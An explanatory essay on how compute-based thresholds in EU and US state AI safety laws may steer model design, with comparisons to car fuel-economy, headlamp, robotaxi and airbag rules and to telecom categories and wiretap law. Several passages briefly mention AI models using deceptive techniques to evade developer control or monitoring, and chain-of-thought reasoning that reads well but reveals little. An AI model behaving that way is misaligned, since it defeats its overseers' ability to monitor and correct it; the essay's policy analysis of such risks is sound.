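# How AI safety rules written around today's model architectures may steer future system design

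## The systems that current AI safety rules describe

AI safety rules are laws and official guidelines that place duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed with narrower laws in 2025 and 2026. The state laws target rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The EU's rules for the largest models address similar harms.

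An AI safety rule has to state which systems it covers. The drafters described the systems they knew, which were large models that a company trains mostly on text, adjusts, releases on a particular date and offers through a chat window. Systems that don't fit this description may not be covered, which gives companies that want to avoid the rule a reason to build them. A rule can therefore influence design even if no lawmaker intended it to. How much it does so depends partly on which stage of making or selling a model the rule applies to.

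### How a company makes and sells a model

A leading language model starts as a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, and often images or sound, and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next ones. Engineers call this self-supervision, because the data already contains the right answers and nobody has to label it by hand. They track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. They usually measure effort by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

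The best-known legal thresholds are based on training compute, which helps determine whether a developer faces the heaviest duties in the EU and in all three states. Some newer proposals would limit the pretraining loss instead. The EU's rules can also apply before a model is finished. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold.

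A freshly pretrained model is good at little besides continuing a text. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of an answer. Post-training makes the model usable. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller collection of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. California's law adds the compute for these later stages to the total, according to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation.

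Developers can also get a capable model more cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that part, according to Maldonado's essay *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

Reinforcement learning has also produced models that write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Longer reasoning tends to give better answers to hard problems, but it uses more computation each time the model runs. The legal thresholds don't count this computation, which is called inference compute. The chain of thought also matters to safety because people can read it. None of the legal definitions in the EU or the three states mentions it, but the state laws' reportable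 incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Reading the chain of thought is one way for a developer to notice this.

The next stage is release. Developers first test the model for dangerous capabilities, and their own staff may use it for some time. They then let customers use it over the internet, or post the weights for anyone to download. Many duties are tied to release. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and developers must publish a report on the model by then. The EU's equivalent is "placing on the market", the first time a company makes the model available in the Union. The Commission also counts internal use if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. California instead requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments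 for internal use, by default every three months.

The US federal government has also begun to intervene when models are released. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new models. That same month, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

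Most people use AI models only through products built around them. A chat product adds standing instructions, filters, stored memories and a search tool. An agent runs the same model in a loop, sometimes for hours without anyone stepping in, with tools for browsing, writing code or sending messages. The EU's AI Act has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a product that a company builds on such a model, and several legislatures have written rules specifically for chatbots. Neither the EU Act nor the state laws define agents, but the states' definition of catastrophic risk covers them indirectly by including a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight".

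### Which models the laws cover

The EU and the American states describe the models they regulate in similar words. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently carry out "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition also mentions models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", which describes pretraining. But the words "including where" introduce that phrase, so self-supervision is an example rather than a condition, and a model that became equally general by some other method would still qualify.

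The Commission's guidelines describe present-day products more closely. As a working indicator, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A robot-control model that outputs only movements would not meet that indicator, however general it was. The guidelines allow that a model may meet the indicator without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it, and they do not bind the courts.

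California defines a "foundation model" as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Only the first condition concerns how the developer made the model. The New York State Assembly's bill text (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat all three conditions word for word. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" once its training compute passes 10^26 operations.

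Outside these statutes, "frontier model" has looser meanings. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term for general-purpose models that outperform all models widely used for at least 12 months. This definition depends on comparing capabilities, not on counting operations.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the strictest duties | Status in early December 2026 |
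|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models. Above 10^25 FLOP the law presumes high-impact capabilities, and so "systemic risk"; the provider can rebut this | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
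| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, with a yearly outside audit | Governor signed it in July 2026; registration from January 1, 2027, safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

The EU's compute line is ten times lower than the American one, and it also works differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above the line only creates a presumption that they do. A company can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if it is just as capable or has an equivalent impact. By contrast, the three states do not count a model under 10^26 operations as a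 frontier model.

The laws also differ in how easily officials can revise them. The Commission can change its thresholds itself through secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates each year from January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The department must consider whether a developer could know before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A count of training operations meets all three criteria fairly well. A capability test does badly on the first because it requires a trained model, so California may well keep some version of the compute threshold after review.

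Congress has several drafts but has not passed a statute. Maldonado notes that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, has the same 10^26 threshold, and ArcaMax reported that it has the same $500 million revenue test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If Congress passed that clause, many of the rules in the table could stop applying during that time.

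On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. An outline for another bipartisan bill followed on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

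### What the developers have to do

The state laws all treat catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or by evading control. The laws impose four main duties, and the EU has a version of most of them.

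- **Framework.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a document that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects the model's weights and manages its own internal use.
- **Evaluation.** Under the EU rules, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must test them by standardised methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, while the states require large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments that their own frameworks call for.
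- **Incident report.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, with a 24-hour limit where lives are in imminent danger, while the EU requires a report "without undue delay".
- **Disclosure.** By the time of release, a developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and in New York and Illinois large developers must also register with the state.

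Illinois adds an outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework.

The disclosure list shows that the drafters had a particular product in mind. Release date, languages and types of output make sense for a chat model that comes out in numbered versions. A regulator would learn less from them about a system that a company updates every day, or about several hundred agents working together inside one company.

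### Design standards and performance standards

A design standard specifies how to build a product, while a performance standard specifies what the product must achieve and leaves the design open. For example, a building code can use a design standard that requires a fire door to be solid timber at least 45 millimetres thick, or a performance standard that requires the door to hold back a standard test fire for half an hour. An inspector can check the thickness with a ruler, but the design standard prevents a manufacturer from selling a thinner door that works better. The performance standard would allow that door, but testing it requires a furnace and a test fire that resembles a real one.

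The AI laws require a developer to write down its own procedures and then follow them, an approach that scholars call management-based regulation. These duties do not fit either type very well, because they do not prescribe an architecture or set a level of safety that a model has to reach. ARI's main complaint is that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

AI safety rules describe the technology mostly through their triggers, the measured features that decide whether a rule applies to a product. A threshold of 10^26 training operations, for example, is based on how a developer made a model. A law with such a trigger can favour one design over another even if its requirements leave developers free to choose, because developers may be able to reach the same capability in a way the trigger does not count. The obvious candidates for this substitution are distillation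 and longer reasoning when the model is used.

Several critics want the trigger to be closer to a performance standard. Maldonado finds "no strong technical basis" for the current definitions and wants a federal body to develop one that depends on capabilities and changes with the technology. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes keeping the 10^26 compute threshold for now, adding a test of $100 million in yearly training costs, and having the regulator move to capabilities later. It would also have developers state their safety thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results. The case for the existing approach, as Rijo gives it, is that compute is easy to count and hard to fake. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how dangerous a model is, and a company planning a training run needs to know whether the rules will apply before it spends the money.

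### Would anyone build differently?

These definitions create limited pressure to change how models are designed. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million, and the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Such a company has little reason to redesign a model just to avoid publishing a document.

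A rule that can delay a release may cost a developer far more than the fine, even if the delay lasts only a few weeks. But the federal interventions of 2026 are a poor example of design pressure because, by ARI's account, they rest on unspecified criteria, and a developer cannot design around criteria it does not know. The pressure is likely to be greatest where a rule is costly and its trigger is clear and cheap to avoid.

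Even then, the effect on safety could go either way. A developer that stays under a compute threshold might build a weaker model, which would probably reduce the risk, or an equally capable one that no regulator examines. A rule about readable reasoning could keep developers with a design that people can check, or it could produce reasoning that reads well but reveals little. Assessing each description therefore requires evidence about whether a developer would build a different system because of it, and whether that system would be easier or harder to keep safe.

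## How a legal line changes a product: the evidence from cars

A simple economic model helps predict when a legal threshold will change a product. A developer picks the design that is worth most to it. If a measured quantity, such as training compute, exceeds a threshold T, the developer must pay a compliance cost K, which includes paperwork, audits and delays. Designs far above T are still worth building, because cutting them back to T would lose the developer far more than K. When a design is only slightly above T, cutting it back may cost less than complying.

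A developer that wants to avoid K has three options. It can shrink the product, using less of the measured quantity and accepting a weaker result. It can substitute, reaching much the same result by a route the rule does not count. Or it can relabel the product, moving it into a different legal category with little real change. (Faking the measurement, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, is fraud and a separate problem.) Only shrinking achieves roughly what the regulator intended.

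### An invented example

Suppose that each tenfold rise in training compute is worth $2 billion to a developer after computing costs, that the legal line is 10^26 operations, and that K, the cost of crossing it, is $10 million. A developer planning a run of twice that size would lose about $600 million by cutting it back to the line, so it pays the $10 million and carries on. A developer planning to go 1% over would lose less than $9 million by cutting back, so it does. The break-even point is about 1.2% above the line, and a developer planning a larger run than that ignores the rule when choosing its size.

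A substitute changes this. Suppose the developer can stay at the line and use some other technique to recover 90% of the value it would have lost. Avoiding the rule now costs a tenth as much, and the band of developers who gain by doing so widens to about 12% above the line. If the substitute recovers 99%, the band reaches about 3.2 times the line. In general, avoidance pays if

C/T < 10^(K / ((1 − s) × V))

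where C is the compute the developer had planned, V is the value of a tenfold rise, and s is the share of the lost value that the substitute recovers after its own costs.

| Share of lost value recovered | Avoidance pays up to (K = $10 million) | Avoidance pays up to (K = $100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% above the line | 12% above the line |
| 90% | 12% above the line | 3.2 times the line |
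| 99% | 3.2 times the line | 100,000 times the line |

The last entry is unrealistic, since no substitute would keep recovering 99% over such a distance, but the pattern is useful. How far a rule steers developers depends on the price of substitutes. A cheap rule can steer them a long way if they have a good substitute, while a rule that costs ten times as much may hardly steer them if they have none.

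The 1.2% figure also depends on the developer wanting a larger model than it can train, perhaps because it has run out of chips. A developer that has already chosen the size at which more compute stops paying for itself loses almost nothing by trimming the run slightly. If the $2 billion is the value before training costs, and those costs rise in proportion to compute, the band with no substitute is about 17% wide. The model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating exact widths.

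Lawmakers accept some avoidance in exchange for a simple line. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely. The harm from such a shortcut depends on how people respond to it, and car regulation offers several decades of evidence about those responses.

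### Japan's weight steps

Japan has had fuel-economy standards since 1979. They set a target for each car according to its weight, and the target falls in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard with a target year of 2010, a car just below 1,520 kilograms had to reach 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 kilograms had to reach only 10.5. Each company had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so making one type of car a few kilograms heavier could lower the whole company's target. Here the advantage lies above the line, so if the model is right, cars should cluster at each step or just past it.

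Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested this with government data on every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups and found more than twice as many versions at each step as at the surrounding weights. When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps. This is the most convincing part of the study, because clusters caused by engineering habit or a taste for round numbers would not have moved when the standard changed.

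To measure the size of the response, Ito and Sallee had to estimate how many cars there would have been at each weight without the steps.

1. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of cars in every group except those at the steps.
2. They compared the actual number at each step with the number the curve predicted. The difference is the excess.
3. They corrected for the fact that the extra cars had come from somewhere. The groups those cars left are emptier than they would otherwise have been, which makes the first curve too low. So they raised it until it accounted for the right total number of cars, recalculated the excess, and repeated this until the answer settled.
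4. They estimated the margin of error by reshuffling the gaps between the curve and the data many times and rerunning the calculation.

In the third step they assumed that every extra car came from the weight band just below. Some probably came from further down, so the estimated weight gains are likely too small.

At the 1,520-kilogram step there were 285 more versions than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. At 2,020 kilograms the ratio was 8.5. Overall, Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of a car's weight. In terms of the model, extra weight was a cheap way to qualify for an easier target.

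The extra weight worked against the standard's purpose, since heavier cars burn more fuel. It also made the roads more dangerous, because a heavy car protects the people inside it but is more likely to kill someone outside it. Using another study's estimate of that risk and a value of $9.3 million per life, Ito and Sallee put the cost at about $2,000 for each affected car, or $1 billion a year. They calculated that each year's new cars would cause about 100 extra deaths over their lifetimes, in a country that had about 6,000 road deaths a year at the time. Ito and Sallee acknowledge that these numbers are rough. Their data cover versions of cars, not sales, so it is a guess that 10% of versions corresponds to 10% of the five million cars sold each year.

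Weight-based targets did have an advantage, since a single target for all cars would have cost the makers of heavy cars far more to meet. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target when companies could not trade credits. Credit trading dealt with the unequal costs better and gave no one a reason to add weight.

### What the clustering test can and cannot find

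If a rule burdens products above a line, the pattern is reversed, with products piling up just below the line and unusually few just above it. Economists developed the test on income taxes, including Pakistan's, where the average tax rate jumps at certain incomes. A wide gap above the line suggests that staying below it sacrifices little value. In the invented example, developers would leave a gap reaching 1.2% above the line if they had no substitute, and 12% if they had one that recovered 90% of the value.

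The test needs many products, because a curve fitted to only a few shows little, and this makes it difficult to apply to AI models. The makers must also be able to control the measured quantity closely, as Japanese carmakers evidently could. The researcher also needs some way to rule out other reasons for a cluster, ideally a change in where the legal line falls. Even in Japan, the 2009 change came with a separate subsidy for buyers of cars that met the new standard, so the later clusters could reflect either incentive.

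A rule can have an effect without causing clustering at its threshold. Ito and Sallee cite Becker and Henderson's research on the US Clean Air Act, which restricts industry in polluted counties but exempts sufficiently small firms. Becker and Henderson found that firms chose to locate in counties where the restrictions did not apply, but found no evidence that firms stayed small to escape them, so data on firm size alone would not have shown the response. By contrast, Sneeringer and Key found evidence that livestock farms downsized to stay under a federal threshold.

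### Footprints and light trucks

The United States bases its fuel-economy targets on a car's footprint, which is roughly the area between its four wheels. Before 2011 all cars faced one standard of 27.5 miles per gallon. Regulators considered smaller cars less safe and worried that carmakers would build them to meet tougher standards, so they gave larger cars easier targets. According to Resources for the Future, a research institute, regulators preferred footprint to weight partly because a footprint rule lets a company benefit from using lighter materials. Under a weight-based rule, a company that replaces steel with aluminium gets a stricter target because the car is lighter.

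Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, tried to predict what carmakers would do under this rule. They simulated competing companies that could change their cars' dimensions, add fuel-saving technology and trade acceleration for fuel economy. The simulation covered 473 vehicles and 21 scenarios with different assumptions, as the news site Science & Enterprise reported, and vehicles got bigger in 20 of them. The exception assumed that buyers placed a low value on size and a high value on acceleration. In the others, average size rose by 2–32%, which lowered fuel economy by 1–4 miles per gallon and raised carbon dioxide emissions by 5–15%.

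American vehicles grew modestly afterwards. According to Resources for the Future, the average footprint increased by about 4% between 2011 and 2022, near the bottom of the predicted range. It is hard to tell how much of this growth the rule caused, because the US target changes smoothly with size. There are no steps for cars to cluster at, so the Japanese method does not work here.

Resources for the Future instead compared the rule's incentive with what buyers would pay. At 2022 credit values, enlarging a vehicle from 45 to 55 square feet without changing its fuel economy earned the manufacturer about $2,700 in compliance credits. Buyers valued the same increase at about $12,000, more than four times as much. A company may still change a design for $2,700 a vehicle, particularly if it was undecided.

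The rules also set easier targets for light trucks than for cars, and a car can qualify as a light truck if it has all-wheel drive and meets a few other conditions. In 2004, for example, Subaru raised its Outback slightly so that it would count as a truck. Resources for the Future estimated that moving a car into the truck category earned about $3,100 in credits in 2022, while buyers would pay about $8,900 for all-wheel drive. Cars fell from about 65% of sales in 2011 to 40% in 2022. The truck category cannot explain the whole shift, because buyers wanted sport utility vehicles anyway, but it let companies meet that demand and get an easier standard as well. The Environmental Protection Agency found that larger vehicles and the move to trucks had together increased average emission rates by about 10%.

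### Headlamps that the law held back

The fuel-economy rules changed cars incrementally. But a design standard can keep a better product off the market entirely, as American headlamp rules did for years at a time.

From the 1940 model year, American cars had sealed-beam headlamps, which combined the filament, reflector and lens in one closed glass unit of a standard size. They were an improvement on earlier lamps because the reflector could not tarnish and any garage could replace the unit. State laws required them, and a federal standard took over in 1968. In the 1960s, manufacturers in Europe introduced halogen bulbs that drivers could replace separately, in lamps shaped to fit the car. European companies had to fit different headlamps to the cars they sold in America. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, did not allow replaceable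 bulbs until 1983, after Ford had asked for the change.

Something similar happened with adaptive beams, which use a camera to detect other road users and dim only the part of the high beam that would dazzle them, leaving the rest of the road lit. Audi was selling them in Europe by 2013. The American standard was written for cars with a low beam and a high beam, each with its own fixed pattern, and did not provide for a beam that was partly both. Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013. NHTSA proposed one in 2018 and allowed adaptive beams in February 2022, a few months after Congress had ordered it to act. The new American test differs from the European one, so companies could not simply activate the lamps they already made.

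In both cases the rule was effectively a ban, because a car with the wrong lamp was illegal however well it lit the road. The drafters had accurately described a good lamp of their time, and that description ruled out later designs.

### Vehicles without a driver

Many US vehicle standards assume that a person is driving, and one requires a brake pedal. Zoox, owned by Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no pedals or steering wheel and four inward-facing seats. The Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) lists eight standards that the vehicle does not fully meet. They cover windshield defrosting, wipers, lighting, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. Some of these requirements have little purpose in a vehicle that nobody inside can drive.

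A company in this position can ask for a temporary exemption. Zoox applied in August 2025, arguing that the standards would otherwise stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. It received the exemption on July 30, 2026. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this as NHTSA's first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. An earlier exemption had let Zoox give free rides but not charge for them. The new one covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Amazon, which owns Zoox, hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), so the exemption would not cover its plans.

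Waymo, the market leader, put its self-driving system into conventionally controlled cars, so it needed no comparable exemption (Quartz, 2026). This looks like the effect of a design standard, but adapting an existing car may have been cheaper anyway. General Motors provides clearer evidence. In July 2024 it shelved the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi without a steering wheel, and said that its self-driving unit, Cruise, would use a version of the Chevrolet Bolt instead. The company cited both regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's unusual design and lower costs.

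Tesla took a third route with its two-seat Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. Car companies in the United States certify their own vehicles, and regulators investigate only if they suspect a problem. Rather than ask for an exemption, Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day with a document titled *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles and says that the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable". If Tesla did so, this would be close to relabelling, since the company would avoid a requirement by reinterpreting the vehicle's legal position instead of changing the vehicle. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears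 Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information.

By September NHTSA had started rewriting eight of the standards, including those for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. It expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has finished. Until then, the existing standards remain in force, as NHTSA said when it announced the Tesla investigation. Those standards specify the brake pedal in detail but include no test of how well the software drives. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving.

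The same assumption appears in rules about how people use vehicles. Federal regulations require warning placards around a disabled truck, which a truck with nobody on board cannot put out. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) calls this a de facto ban on driverless commercial trucks. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would allow cab-mounted beacons instead, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let manufacturers build vehicles without manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that it advanced in a House panel in February, but in June Holland & Knight still considered the prospects of broader legislation uncertain.

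These episodes do not show that driverless vehicles are safer, or that regulators should have let them onto the road sooner. A requirement that delays an unproven vehicle may prevent accidents even if its drafters never had such a vehicle in mind. But it does so by chance, because whether a robotaxi passes the brake-pedal rule depends on whether it has a pedal, regardless of how well it is programmed.

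### Airbags, and why that mandate worked better

Car regulation has also helped safety technology spread. In 1984 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in protection that worked without any action by the occupant, starting with 10% of cars in the 1987 model year and reaching all of them by 1990. The test was a crash into a barrier at 30 miles an hour, with limits on the forces on a dummy's head, chest and legs. Carmakers could use any equipment that passed.

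Many companies chose the cheapest option, a seat belt that closed automatically, sometimes on a motorised track along the door frame. These belts passed the test, but people found them annoying and some disconnected them. The performance standard allowed this substitution because the test dummy always wore the belt. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017.

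Like the headlamp rule, the airbag law named a particular device, but the two cases differed in several ways. The crash test already measured something close to the harm regulators cared about, and it stayed in place after Congress named the device. Carmakers had been selling airbags for years, so lawmakers knew the technology worked. The law also set only a minimum. Companies could add side airbags, better belts or a stronger frame, whereas the headlamp rule prevented them from fitting a better lamp. And because the airbag law applied to every new car, no company could avoid it by making a car slightly smaller or lighter.

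The test still shaped the product, because carmakers optimised airbags for the dummy it used. The dummy was the size of an average man, and carmakers had to protect it even when it was not wearing a seat belt, which took a very forceful airbag. In low-speed crashes, those airbags killed close to 300 people, most of them children and many of the others small adults. NHTSA allowed weaker airbags in 1997, and in 2000 it added tests with dummies representing small women and children.

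## Telecommunications and internet services built to fit legal categories

Communications law often sorts services into categories, while most car rules apply to things an inspector can check, such as weight or a brake pedal. The same service may count as telephony or computing, or as a public or a private transmission, and its legal duties differ greatly depending on the category. Engineers can sometimes move a service from one category to another by rearranging the equipment behind it, without customers noticing.

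### Basic and enhanced services

American telephone companies were common carriers, which had to serve everyone at published rates under the supervision of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Computer companies had no such duties, so when people began using distant computers over telephone lines, the FCC had to decide which rules applied. In 1971, it first tried classifying services by the kind of processing they involved. Within a few years, computing and communications had become so intertwined that the FCC could find no lasting boundary between them, as a federal appeals court recounted in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*.

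The FCC's second attempt, the Computer II decision of 1980, separated basic from enhanced services. A basic service only transmits information. An enhanced service also uses a computer to change the format, content, code or protocol of the customer's information, supplies additional or different information, or lets the customer interact with stored information. Carriers still had to sell basic transmission to all customers on equal terms, as the D.C. Circuit (1982) noted when it upheld the scheme. Enhanced services were exempt from common-carrier regulation, but AT&T and the regional Bell companies could generally offer them only through structurally separate businesses, according to the FCC (1992).

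In Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality*, a former FCC engineer who worked on the wording recalls that an early draft began "with an air of finality we now decide". He reminded his colleague that the first attempt had just failed because of unforeseen technical change.

The legal categories affected where companies put their computers. AT&T had planned to build voice mail into its telephone exchanges, but storing messages made it an enhanced service, and the FCC refused a waiver in 1981. Other companies wanted enhanced status because it freed them from filing tariffs and, from 1983, from paying the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local networks. In 1987 the FCC considered ending the exemption from those charges but kept it. Internet providers later benefited from the exemption, so many Americans could dial in with a local call and stay online all evening without a per-minute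 bill.

The FCC acknowledged that some services might count as enhanced solely because they included protocol processing, in which the network translates between data formats. In the 1990s it reviewed AT&T's InterSpan, a frame relay service that carried packets of data between business sites, and decided that frame relay was basic. Where AT&T sold an enhanced version, the FCC required it to offer the underlying basic service separately. In 2002, however, the FCC classified cable broadband as a single "information service", the successor to the enhanced category, without separating out a basic service. The Supreme Court upheld that classification in 2005.

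Computer II largely succeeded in letting data services develop without telephone regulation. Independent data companies gained access to the lines they needed, while the telephone companies bore the cost of separation. Commissioner Quello (1980), in *Position Paper of Commissioner James H. Quello*, doubted there was a good reason to stop the dominant carriers' enhanced-service subsidiaries from owning transmission facilities.

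The scheme worked because engineers could separate transmission from everything built on it. AI products are harder to divide. A developer can sell a model without its search tool, but the product's abilities come from the weights, tools and inference compute together, so a regulator could not judge how dangerous the whole product was by testing the model alone.

### A standard socket for any device

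For decades, AT&T's tariffs prohibited customers from attaching any equipment that the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter's Carterfone linked a two-way radio to the telephone network when an operator placed an ordinary handset in its cradle. AT&T objected to the device even though it needed no electrical connection to the line.

In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC ruled against AT&T. Its test, which the First Circuit (1977) later quoted, protected uses that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". But the FCC also let carriers file new tariffs to protect the network, according to the online History of Computer Communications. AT&T used these tariffs to require its own hardware between the network and a customer's device. It also kept control of the equipment that sent dialling signals, as the FCC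 described in a later order.

The carriers and state regulators warned that outside equipment would damage the network. History of Computer Communications recounts how the national association of state regulators and 17 state commissions examined 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded in 1973 that it had harmed telephone service. Under the FCC's Part 68 rules, adopted in 1975, a manufacturer had to show that a device stayed within limits on matters such as voltage and signal power. Once the manufacturer had registered the device, customers could plug it into a standard socket without renting a protective box from AT&T.

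This was a performance standard applied at the interface. The FCC did not need to know whether a device was a telephone, a fax machine or a modem, which turns computer data into signals that a telephone line can carry. Early modems often had rubber cups that held a telephone handset, partly because the tariffs prevented a direct connection. Part 68 let manufacturers connect modems directly to the line and build them into computers. But its limits on signal power still affected the product, and in the late 1990s they kept "56K" modems to about 53 kilobits per second when receiving data.

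Customers and independent manufacturers gained most, and AT&T lost its control over equipment. Part 68 worked because the harm it addressed had to pass through the socket as an electrical signal that engineers could measure. Harm passing through an AI model's text interface cannot be measured in a comparable way, because the same channel carries both chemistry lessons and instructions for making a weapon, and the harm may depend on what the reader already knows. A standard connection could make it easier for outsiders to test different models, but it would not prevent harm the way a voltage limit does.

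### Building in a wiretap

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required carriers to build networks in which they could isolate a suspect's communications and deliver them to officials with legal authority. Congress passed it because digital switching and mobile phones were making it harder for police to tap calls. The act did not let law enforcement dictate a particular design, and it exempted information services, which at first left most of the internet outside the law.

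However, the statute allowed for new technology by letting the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC used this power to cover broadband providers and internet telephone services that could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. An appeals court upheld the extension in 2006. Services that worked in only one direction, or only between their own users, did not fit the definition. This gave companies a possible reason to avoid connecting fully to the telephone network, but many messaging apps had other reasons to stay separate, including cost.

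Steven Bellovin, Vint Cerf, Whitfield Diffie and other engineers objected in 2006 that internet calls lacked the fixed switch that telephone wiretaps relied on. Callers can connect from anywhere, and the company that sets up a call may not carry the sound, which travels over networks owned by others. To guarantee a tap, providers might have to route calls through a central point they would not otherwise need, and attackers could target that point. In a similar attack in Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated wiretapping functions in Vodafone's switches and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

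The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which US officials attribute to China, revived the objection in 2024. Officials said the hackers could locate millions of people and record calls at will. The FBI has confirmed that the hackers copied some information from systems used for police wiretaps. Such systems attract spies because they can reveal whom the police are watching.

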